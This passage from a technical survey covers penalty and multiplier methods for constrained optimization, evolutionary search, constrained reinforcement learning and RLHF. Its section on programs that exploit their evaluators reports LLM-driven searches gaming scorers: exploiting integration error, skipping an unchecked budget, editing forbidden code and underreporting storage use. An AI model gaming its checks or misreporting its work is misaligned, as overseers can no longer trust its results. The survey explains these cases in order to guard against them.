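Other studies have kept the constraint method fixed and varied the search algorithm. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello's survey describes a comparison by Elsayed and colleagues of ten genetic algorithms, all using the feasibility rules, in which none was clearly superior. The type of algorithm mattered more. When the same group tested two versions of a scheme with several cooperating populations, the version using differential evolution performed better across 60 problems than the one using a genetic algorithm.

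In 2003, Miettinen and colleagues compared five penalty methods in genetic algorithms on 33 problems. An adaptive penalty was the most efficient, while a penalty without parameters was the most reliable. The best choice, even among penalty methods, can therefore depend on whether efficiency or reliability matters more.

Another difficulty is measuring computation fairly. Tests of the homomorphous mapping, the decoder that turns points in a cube into feasible solutions, counted only evaluations of the objective, not the work of finding the boundary. The counts therefore understated the computation behind its good results. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues left repair out of their comparison because its extra evaluations would have given it an unfair advantage. That solves the problem for their study, but a user who can repair candidates with little computation would want to know how repair compares.

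### What the benchmarks leave out

Hellwig and Beyer sort constraints by what a search can know about them:

- Can the program measure how badly a candidate breaks the constraint, or only whether it does?
- Does an infeasible candidate still have a meaningful objective value?
- Can the program check the constraint directly, or does it have to run a simulation?
- Does the problem statement mention the constraint at all?

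Apart from the limits on single variables, the constraints in the CEC sets are all convenient to work with because they are measurable, known in advance and quick to check, and can be violated during the search. A simulation that crashes for some designs is at the other extreme, since the locations of the crashes are not known in advance and a crash gives no measure of violation. Most of the methods compared above need such a measure, so their benchmark results are of little use in predicting how they would perform on such a problem.

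The test problems also have formulas, and sometimes a formula removes the difficulty. Problem g11 asks for the minimum of $x_1^2 + (x_2-1)^2$ subject to $x_2 = x_1^2$. Replacing $x_1^2$ with $x_2$ leaves

$$x_2 + (x_2 - 1)^2,$$

which has its minimum of 0.75 at $x_2 = 0.5$. The equality has disappeared, and one line of algebra has done the work of tens of thousands of evaluations. The competitions expect an algorithm to treat the formulas as a black box, which is reasonable as a stand-in for a simulator. But an engineer who really has the formulas should use them. Collections of constrained problems for conventional solvers already exist in modelling languages such as GAMS and AMPL.

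The competition budgets are unrealistic for an engineer who can evaluate designs only by simulation. If each evaluation takes an hour, one competition run with 10 variables would take almost 23 years. Some practitioners instead fit a fast approximation to a small number of simulations and search that. In 2019 Li and colleagues did so with kriging, a statistical model that predicts the objective and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They chose new designs to simulate by predicted value and expected improvement. Penalizing the predicted value while constraining the expected improvement worked best on two test functions and a beam design, though the user still has to choose the size of the penalty.

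Real engineering problems are not necessarily better tests. Hellwig and Beyer complain that published applications are often impossible to reproduce, because data are missing or the model rests on unstated assumptions. In their view, such studies show that an algorithm can be applied, not that it is superior. Published results for the welded beam can also mislead, because the problem has two versions with different stress formulas. A reader who compared Deb's best known cost of 2.38 with the 1.725 given in the study of 12 constraint methods would wrongly credit the newer methods with a 28% saving.

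Hellwig and Beyer had higher hopes for COCO, a platform that runs experiments and processes results uniformly. By 2018 it held results for 231 algorithms on problems without constraints, and its constrained suite was nearly complete. COCO tests each function in several slightly different versions, for example with the optimum moved, so tuning an algorithm to one version helps less. However, its constraints are measurable and quick to check, like those in the CEC sets.

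## How searches have exploited penalties and violation measures

A search returns whatever scores best, so if the score doesn't match the problem the designer had in mind, the answer may not solve that problem. The mismatch may come from the shape of the penalty, the measure of violation, the rule that adjusts the penalty weight, or the program that computes the score.

### A false optimum outside the feasible region

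On the problem with the crescent-shaped feasible region, 11 of Deb's 50 runs with Powell and Skolnick's method and a weight of 1 found nothing feasible. They converged to a false optimum that the penalty itself had created. The task is to minimize

$$(x_1^2 + x_2 - 11)^2 + (x_1 + x_2^2 - 7)^2.$$

Without constraints, the objective's minimum is 0 at (3, 2). The feasible region is a crescent between two circles of radius 2.2 whose centers are 0.05 apart, so it is at most 0.05 wide. The best feasible point is about (2.247, 2.382), where the objective is 13.59.

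Deb follows one of the failed runs. None of its 50 starting candidates was feasible, and after ten generations the population was stuck at about (2.891, 2.118). Powell and Skolnick's shift is the same for every infeasible candidate, so until a feasible one appears, selection depends only on the objective plus the weighted violation:

| Point | Objective | Violation | Sum at weight 1 | Sum at weight 10 |
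|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.891, 2.118), where the run got stuck | 0.42 | 3.38 | 3.79 | 34.2 |
| (3, 2), the unconstrained minimum | 0 | 4.11 | 4.11 | 41.1 |
| (2.26, 2.38), just outside the crescent | 13.19 | 0.06 | 13.25 | 13.8 |

At a penalty weight of 1, a candidate just outside the feasible region scores worse than one far outside it. The lowest possible sum of objective and penalty is 3.77, at about (2.90, 2.08), very close to where the run stopped. The best feasible point has the lowest sum only when the weight exceeds about 6.9, so a weight of 1 is far below what the minimum penalty rule requires.

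Powell and Skolnick's shift guarantees that no infeasible candidate beats a feasible one, but this has no effect until the population contains a feasible candidate. Before then, the weight can still do harm, which the guarantee makes easy to overlook. The nearest feasible point is about 0.67 from the false optimum. These runs used no mutation, and their crossover usually placed children near their parents, so a population that had converged at the false optimum had very little chance of landing in the crescent.

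Deb then started a run from the same 50 candidates, with the same settings but his own feasibility rules. After ten generations the population had spread around and inside the crescent, and the run ended within 0.54% of the optimum. Only the ranking of candidates had changed, so the ranking must have caused the difference in results.

### Slack in the measure of violation

A search can also benefit from violations the program does not count. On g05, which has equality constraints, Runarsson and Yao's best run scored 5,126.497, slightly below the true optimum of 5,126.498. They attributed this to the tolerance on the equalities, which also explains why Takahama and Sakai's runs on g11 ended just below its optimum.

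Raising the penalty weight would not have changed either result, because the program recorded a violation of zero. Only a smaller tolerance would help. A small tolerance lowers the best value by roughly the tolerance times the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier on g11 is 1, but if it were 10,000, a tolerance of 0.0001 would lower the best value by about 1.

An error in the last decimal place hardly matters to an engineer, but it matters more when researchers compare methods, because a looser tolerance can improve the result even if the search is no better. Runarsson and Yao point out that their tolerance was stricter than one used in earlier work.

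They also found a more serious case in the published results for g04. Koziel and Michalewicz had reported −30,664.5 as by far the best value from any evolutionary system. Homaifar, Lai and Qi had already published a solution close to the true optimum of −30,665.5, but it violated two constraints. A table listing only objective values would have ranked this invalid solution first. The multi-level penalty used by Homaifar, Lai and Qi squares each violation, which may partly explain why their search produced an invalid solution.

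Searches can also exploit a measure that only counts violated constraints, because a candidate that has broken a constraint can break it further without raising the count. Suppose one welded beam has three times the permitted stress and another exceeds its stress and deflection limits by 1% each. The first violates one constraint and the second violates two, so the count favors the first, which is far more likely to fail. If the score also includes the cost of the beam, selection will favor making the first beam even thinner.

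### Rules that set the penalty too low

Adaptive penalties can fail in another way, because the population's history determines the penalty weight. Coello Coello warns that in Smith and Tate's method, the penalty vanishes if the best objective value overall is also the best feasible one.

Suppose a knapsack search has found AC, worth 90, but has never evaluated an overweight set. The gap is then zero. Mutation now produces AB, which is worth 100 and exceeds the limit by 1. With a threshold of 2 and an exponent of 2, its score depends on what else the search has seen:

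| Most valuable set seen so far | Gap | Penalty on AB | Score of AB | Score of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC (gap not yet updated for AB) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| AB | 10 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 90 |
| ABC | 40 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| ABCD | 50 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 90 |

AB wins until the search evaluates an overweight set worth much more than AB. The error may not last, since evaluating ABC raises the gap to 40 even if selection then rejects ABC. But a population that stays close to the boundary gets the lowest penalties, and the penalty should prevent a final answer just outside the boundary.

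Coello Coello presents this as a potential danger and reports no run in which it happened. He also describes the opposite danger, that the penalty becomes very large for every infeasible candidate if the best feasible value is much worse than the best overall. Coit and Smith replied that this seldom happens in practice because their selection strategies exclude candidates far from the feasible region, but they still proposed different values for the first generations.

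Coello Coello guarded against a similar failure in his own method by judging each evolved pair of weights only by the feasible solutions it produced. If he had used the average fitness of all solutions, zero weights would have scored higher than useful ones in the knapsack example. With both weights at zero, the population would converge to copies of ABCD, with an average of 140. With a weight of 11 on the excess, a successful search would converge to AC, with an average of 90. He does not say that he had seen the method fail without this precaution.

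### Programs that exploit their evaluators

In AlphaEvolve, a candidate is a computer program rather than a list of numbers or a set of items, as in the examples so far. A large language model mutates promising programs by editing their code, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each new program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from trying the system on 67 mathematical problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions.

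One common loophole comes from checking a condition at a limited number of points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ passes because it equals 1 at all 11 points, although it falls to −1 halfway between them.

The first problem the team attempted went wrong in a related way. It asks for a function $f$ that makes

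$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

as large as possible. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411, which made such errors easy to recognize. On a problem without a known limit, a slightly inflated score could pass for a discovery.

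Georgiev and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, but they say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. For such functions, the integral in the numerator varies linearly with the shift between multiples of the step width. The evaluator can therefore find the minimum by checking a limited number of shifts, which leaves no integration error for the search to exploit. This remedy restricts the candidates, as a decoder does, so no penalty is necessary.

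They used other safeguards on other problems. On a problem where the score depends on the last point where a function changes sign, they compared a fast floating-point evaluator with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. On a problem about polynomials, they scored candidates at a small number of points and rechecked the results at more points after the search. For the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, they penalized every overlap. When the total fell below about $10^{-20}$, they could prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby, so the tolerance did no harm. In 11 dimensions, this raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

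Georgiev and colleagues' packing problems show that the old trouble with squared penalties can return in a new system. The task is to fit $n$ copies of a shape into the smallest possible enlarged copy of it. The score they minimize is the scale of the container plus the total area of overlap. They write that they chose this penalty so that no locally optimal arrangement contains overlapping shapes, but an area penalty cannot guarantee this when a corner presses against a side.

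The best packing of five unit squares has one in each corner of the container and the fifth in the middle, turned by 45 degrees, and needs a container with a side of about 2.707. If each corner square pushes a distance $d$ into the middle one, the side shrinks to $2.707 - 1.414d$ and the total overlap area is $4d^2$. The score, which is the sum of the two, is smallest at $d \approx 0.18$, where the side is only 2.457 and the score is 2.582, lower than for any valid packing. Multiplying the area by 1,000 would reduce the best depth to about 0.00018 but not to zero. A penalty on depth instead of area would remove the overlap completely with any weight above about 0.35. The text calls the penalty "big", so the actual program may have used a larger weight than the printed formula, and the remaining overlaps may have been small enough to correct. Johann Schellhorn, who was not on the team, later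 analyzed and refined its two record packings of hexagons.

Other program searches have failed because the evaluator did not check a requirement. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) looked for better ways to save memory when a language model reads a long text. The model stores data about each piece of text it has read, and an eviction policy decides which entries to keep within a fixed budget. Two evolved policies kept everything. The evaluator accepted any list of entries without checking its length, which was like running the knapsack search without a weight limit. The researchers added a check that the length equals the budget, corrected both programs and reran the benchmark.

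A later high score in the same project came from a program with changes to code that was not supposed to be edited. The search software marked the editable part but did not enforce its limits for the type of edit used in this search, and its default instructions to the language model did not mention those limits. The researchers discarded the result and reported an earlier program instead.

In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve had to find a quantity that falls as a geometric procedure simplifies a singularity, a point where a shape is not smooth. Each candidate had access to information that included the number of exceptional divisors, geometric objects that the procedure creates as it runs. Some early candidates used such signals, which mainly show how much time has passed. A constant minus a growing counter falls, but it does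 not measure the singularity. Redesigning the task until the score matched the mathematical goal fixed the problem, and took more time than any other part of the project.

*Vulcan* (2025) describes a case in which the evaluator relied on candidates to report their own storage use. A language model wrote rules for deciding which data to remove from a cache, and each rule had to report how much extra information it stored about each item. The model consistently underreported this amount. After 50 rounds, the rules appeared to perform 3% to 5.1% better than a simple method that removes the oldest item first, but part of this gain came from the false reports.

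One way to prevent such failures is for the evaluator to supply the vulnerable parts itself. In *Progress over Points* (2025), programs competed to train a language model to a given level of error as quickly as possible. When the evaluator ran each program, it replaced the program's data selection and error formula with its own. The best evolved program took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record.

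*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a separate AI agent reads each candidate's code after evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates that fail this check cannot become parents, because even one with an inflated score could fill the population with its descendants. This is a death penalty with an AI agent as the feasibility test. It may catch violations of rules that nobody wrote down, but it doesn't measure how serious a violation is, and the agent can make mistakes.

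### Mispriced constraints and missing ones

Researchers rarely described the failures of penalty functions as cheating. Deb wrote that a penalty "distorts" the objective. Runarsson and Yao wrote of underpenalization and overpenalization, and saw the whole task as balancing the objective and the penalty. Coello Coello blamed badly chosen penalty factors. Michalewicz came closest to the newer language of cheating when he described the reward for breaking the constraints of g10 as irresistible.

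The older wording attributes the failures to something the designer can change. It also explains them without implying that the search intended to cheat, since ordinary selection was enough to lead Deb's population to a false optimum. It led to useful remedies, including the feasibility rules and stochastic ranking.

But it suits only constraints that the program measures. If the program records a violation and the infeasible candidate still wins, the constraint is mispriced, and a higher weight or a different comparison rule can help. If the program records no violation, there is nothing for the weight to multiply:

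| Case | Violation the program records | Effect of a much higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| False optimum near the crescent | 3.38 | removes it |
| Five overlapping squares | overlap area of 0.125 | makes the overlap smaller |
| g05 result below the true optimum | 0 | none |
| Cache rule that reports too little | less than the true amount | may favor even lower reports |
| Eviction policy that keeps everything | not measured | none |

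The feasibility rules and the epsilon comparison would not have ruled out the eviction policies either, because those policies satisfied every constraint the program checked and had the best objective value. Someone had to notice that the results made no sense and add the missing constraint.

Early researchers probably missed this distinction because of the problems they studied. Their benchmarks listed every constraint, so any solution that satisfied the list was correct by definition. Their candidates also had few ways to interfere with the scoring. A list of 13 numbers can exploit a tolerance or a rounding error, but it cannot edit the program that evaluates it. An evolved program can sometimes edit its evaluator, and a language model may write the necessary change in a single mutation.

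## Penalty weights and multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the expected total reward. As in evolutionary search, a requirement affects training only if the designer builds it in.

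In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs a cost whenever it touches a hazard. Hazards often lie on the way to the goal. A constrained Markov decision process, the standard way to state such a problem, keeps reward and cost apart:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. The limit applies to the average over many runs of the task, called episodes. A single episode may exceed it.

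### From a fixed weight to a multiplier

The simplest approach trains the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, with a fixed $\lambda$. Unlike an exterior penalty, which applies only to violations, this penalizes every unit of cost. If the limit allows 25 contacts per episode, a robot that makes 25 can still improve its score by making fewer, and a high $\lambda$ may make it so cautious that it reaches few goals.

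The Lagrangian method adjusts $\lambda$ during training instead. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the update as

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

With a limit of 25 and $K_I = 0.01$, an average of 65 contacts raises $\lambda$ by 0.4, and an average of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule multiplies or divides the weight by a constant based only on whether the best candidate was feasible, so a tiny violation and a huge one have the same effect. The additive rule changes the multiplier less as the cost approaches the limit, and the multiplier can stop changing when the cost reaches it. However, doubling makes large changes in fewer updates. Ten doublings raise a weight from 0.01 to above 10, whereas the additive rule with $K_I = 0.01$ and a steady excess of 1 needs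 999 updates to reach 10.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a method for models that handle images as well as text, updates the logarithm of the multiplier, so each violation multiplies $\lambda$ by a factor. This is closer to Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule, although here the factor depends on the size of the violation.

### Why multipliers oscillate

The policy needs time to respond to a new multiplier, and this delay can cause swings. Suppose each policy update raises the cost by 1 as the policy learns to increase reward, and lowers it by $\lambda$ because of the penalty. The right multiplier is then 1. In the table, the cost starts at its limit, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and $K_I = 1$. The last two columns show the results with a second term in the rule.

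| Update | Excess cost | $\lambda$ | Excess cost, with added term | $\lambda$, with added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the ordinary rule, the cost returns to its limit by update 3, but $\lambda$ is still 2, so the cost keeps falling. By the time $\lambda$ has come down, the cost is too low, and the cycle repeats.

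Stooke and colleagues recognized this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and integral control is prone to oscillation. They added two terms that engineers commonly use with it:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum (never allowed below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, reacts at once and disappears as soon as the excess does. The derivative term, $K_D\partial$, raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. The table's last two columns use $K_P = 1$ and $K_D = 0$.

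Stooke and colleagues found that the ordinary multiplier overshot or oscillated in most Safety Gym tasks. For a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed most of the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The new rule has three settings instead of one, but its results are less sensitive to $K_I$.

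The benefit may depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary multiplier in its own tests, even after considerable tuning.

Like penalty weights, multipliers depend on units. If all rewards become ten times larger, the right multiplier and the controller's settings must also grow tenfold. Stooke and colleagues avoided this dependence by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Training was then almost identical when they changed the scale of the rewards a hundredfold.

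### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default across deep learning. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some requirements are non-negotiable. A model that exceeds a phone's memory, for example, can't run on it.
2. In a nonconvex problem, there may be no fixed weight at which the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one.
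3. Where a suitable weight exists, finding it takes repeated training runs.
4. A fixed weight turns a requirement into something to trade against performance, and people can relax it without anyone noticing.

They conclude that designers should start from the constrained problem and then choose a method for solving it.

The first premise limits the argument's scope. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold.

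For the second premise, they minimize $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. But when $c$ is below 1, the weighted sum $\cos x + c \sin x$ has its minimum at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. When $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes $\cos x$ larger than it needs to be. The same problem arises in the knapsack example if loads may exceed the weight limit by up to 3, because the best set is then ABD, which no linear penalty ranks first.

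This premise does not apply to penalties that are zero unless the limit is exceeded. In the knapsack example, any weight above 20 on excess beyond 3 ranks ABD first. In the cosine example, any weight above about 1.73 on $\max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$ gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalties of this kind, so the premise does not apply to most of the evolutionary methods in earlier sections. A plain multiplier also fails on the cosine example, and it found the solution only with a sufficiently strong proportional term, which Ramirez and colleagues describe as equivalent to an augmented Lagrangian.

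The third premise has the best experimental support. In one replicated example, the task was to train a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. It took seven runs with different fixed weights to come within one percentage point of that target. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The experimenters tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier:

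| | Values that landed on the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0 of 20 | 74% at the weight closest to the target |
| Multiplier step size | 15 of 20 | 84% |

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable weight. A run took about five seconds, so further tuning would have been easy here, but it would take much more computing time for a large model. The multiplier added 5% to the running time in this test and 2% in the other.

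The fourth premise is that stated limits improve accountability, because raising a limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. However, a developer can publish a limit and test the finished model against it whichever training method they used, so the premise supports stating limits more than it supports any particular way of enforcing them.

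Multipliers can also oscillate or diverge in practice, and the usual remedies add their own settings. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues accept both objections but reply that a fixed penalty doesn't help with either problem.

### What an average limit allows

The second premise is also weaker in reinforcement learning, because a policy can randomize. Suppose a policy packs the knapsack many times and the average excess weight may be at most 3. Packing ABD every time earns 110. Packing ABC, which is 4 over the weight limit, three-quarters of the time and AC the rest earns an average of 120, with an average excess of exactly 3. But three-quarters of those loads are more than 3 over the limit, whereas ABD never is.

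Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove a general result about the duality gap in such problems in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. By weak duality, the best penalized score is never below the best reward achievable within the limits. The duality gap is the difference between the two when the multiplier is chosen to minimize the best penalized score. In the knapsack with an allowance of 3, that minimum is 120, at a multiplier of 10. The gap is 10 if the policy has to pick one set and zero if it can mix sets.

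The proof uses the same kind of mixing:

1. Take the best policies for two different limits.
2. For each, record how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight.
3. Average the two records. Some randomized policy produces exactly this average, so its expected reward and costs are also averages of the original two.
4. The best reward, plotted against the limit, therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. ABD lies in just such a dip, and mixing AC and ABC fills it.
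5. A standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare. It allows any randomized policy and applies only to limits on expected totals. Paternain and colleagues show that using a neural network to represent the policy adds a duality gap, which shrinks as the network approximates policies more closely. The result can fail if the policy must also allow for uncertainty about how its actions affect its surroundings. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

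*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses whether constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than the ordinary kind once the right multipliers are known. Knowing them may not be enough. At a multiplier of 10, AC, ABC and every mixture of them have the same penalized score, so training with that fixed weight could produce a policy that always packs ABC and breaks even the average limit.

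A changing multiplier can produce the right mixture over time. With the original weight limit of 10, the knapsack's multiplier keeps moving between values where AC is best and values where ABC is best. It falls by one step after each AC load and rises by four after each ABC load, so with small steps the search packs AC four times for every ABC. The loads average exactly 10 in weight and 98 in value, but the last one may still be overweight.

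For some uses, a limit on average cost is the wrong requirement. *Saute RL* reports costs from a task in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards. With a PID-controlled multiplier, the mean cost per episode was 13.7, but the 90th percentile was 48 and the 99th was 83. The paper's own method gives the policy its remaining cost allowance at each step. It reduced the mean cost to 0.2 and both percentiles to zero, while the average reward fell only from 2.91 to 2.81.

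Another approach corrects each action before the agent carries it out, as repair corrects a candidate before scoring. Paternain and colleagues describe methods that move an unsafe action into a set known to be safe. If a robot proposes speeds of 3 and 4 for two motors and their sum may be at most 5, the smallest correction gives 2 and 3, by the same calculation as the gradient repair in an earlier section. Correcting actions can protect every step, but the designer has to know enough about their effects to tell which are safe.

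### Evolved policies with constraints

Some researchers have applied evolutionary constraint handling directly to reinforcement learning. They built on a 2018 method by Khadka and Tumer, which trains one policy by gradients and supplies it with varied experience from a population of other policies evolved only for reward.

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested a penalty applied only to the gradient-trained policy. They trained five simulated robots with a limit on average motor torque and tried eight fixed penalty weights from 0.00001 to 100. No weight worked well for every robot. With weights of 1 or more, violations often fell at first and then rose again. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the population, which kept supplying experience from policies that had earned high rewards by exceeding the limit.

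Hu and colleagues therefore used stochastic ranking to select the population and gave every policy its own multiplier. Xin Yao, who introduced stochastic ranking with Runarsson, co-wrote the paper, which directly links the two fields. On two of the five robots, only the combined method met the torque limit. On two others, no method met it, but the combined method came closest. On the fifth, every method met it. Using only stochastic ranking or only the multipliers worked less well, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that both parts of the system must account for the constraint.

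*Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses stochastic ranking, because penalty weights are hard to adjust. It compares policies only with others trained on the same problem, so no policy ranks higher for being trained on an easier problem. *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (Diouane, Lucchi and Patil, 2022) instead presents an evolution strategy that provably converges even with only noisy estimates of the objective and constraints.

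Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule, by contrast, seems to resemble a multiplier only in form. Stooke and colleagues trace their method to classical optimization, including the work of Hestenes and Powell, which augmented Lagrangians in evolution strategies also draw on. A small change in the weight often makes no difference to tournament selection, but in gradient training it changes the direction of every policy update.

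### Multipliers in language-model training

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training raises the predicted reward of the language model's responses. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones.

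The original constraint required every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, a limit on the average cost replaced it, enforced by a multiplier. With an average limit of zero, three harmless responses with a cost of −1 can offset one harmful response with a cost of 3. An extra setting makes the limit stricter, but the limit still applies to the average.

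After three rounds of training, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's own test prompts. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the team also collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round, wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. In GPT-4's judgment, very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the multiplier did. If Paternain and colleagues' theorem roughly holds here, some fixed weight should allow a similar trade-off, so Dai and colleagues' result is better evidence that such a weight is hard to find than that none exists.

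In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to keep a model from exploiting its reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, and scored its replies for similarity to a reference reply and for matching that reply's intent. Raising either score improved an independent measure of quality up to a certain value, which they called a proxy point, and made it worse beyond that.

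Their most successful method held both scores at their proxy points while keeping the model as close as possible to its original version. If a score rose too far, its multiplier could become negative, so that further increases reduced the reward. The method beat fixed weights tuned over the same number of runs, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the method needs good estimates of the proxy points, which take either several runs or repeated checks against the independent measure. That measure combined other automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the replies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a reward model based on a language model, as a baseline for its own method.

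Much of the work since then has tried to replace the average limit or the changing multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor to Safe RLHF that requires high confidence that the model is safe, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, so researchers have not settled the question Ramirez and colleagues raised.

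Multiplier methods can also oscillate, as in the knapsack example that alternates between AC and ABC. Moskovitz and colleagues note that standard multiplier methods guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies produced during training. However, developers normally release the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update and claims that it makes the last policy itself converge.

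## The KL penalty in training language models

Safe RLHF penalizes responses that a cost model scores as harmful. The more common penalty in RLHF depends on how far training has moved a language model's output probabilities from those of an earlier version, the reference model. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained only to raise its predicted reward may learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the penalty.

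### What the penalty charges for

For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives the answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the reference model does. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training maximizes the average reward $r(y)$ minus $b$ times this divergence, where $b$ is the penalty weight. A model writes an answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole answer is the sum of the corresponding logarithms for its tokens. A program can therefore apply the penalty to each token separately and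 add the reward at the end.

The best policy has a simple formula. Putting reward and penalty into one sum gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - b\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = b\ln Z - b\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities $\pi^*(y)$ add up to 1. Only the last divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum therefore multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/b}$ and rescales the results.

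Suppose that the reference model gives a flawed answer 1% of the time, and that the reward model scores it 5 points above the only alternative:

| Penalty weight $b$ | Share of flawed answers at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The KL penalty discourages departures from the reference model but does not rule out the flawed answer. In the knapsack example, any weight above 10 made a feasible set the best one. Here no finite weight brings the flawed answer's probability back down to 1%, and keeping it below 2% takes a weight of more than 7.1. A weight that large would hold back a good answer just as much. If the 1% answer deserved its 5 extra points, the table would be the same, because the formula contains only the reward and the reference probability.

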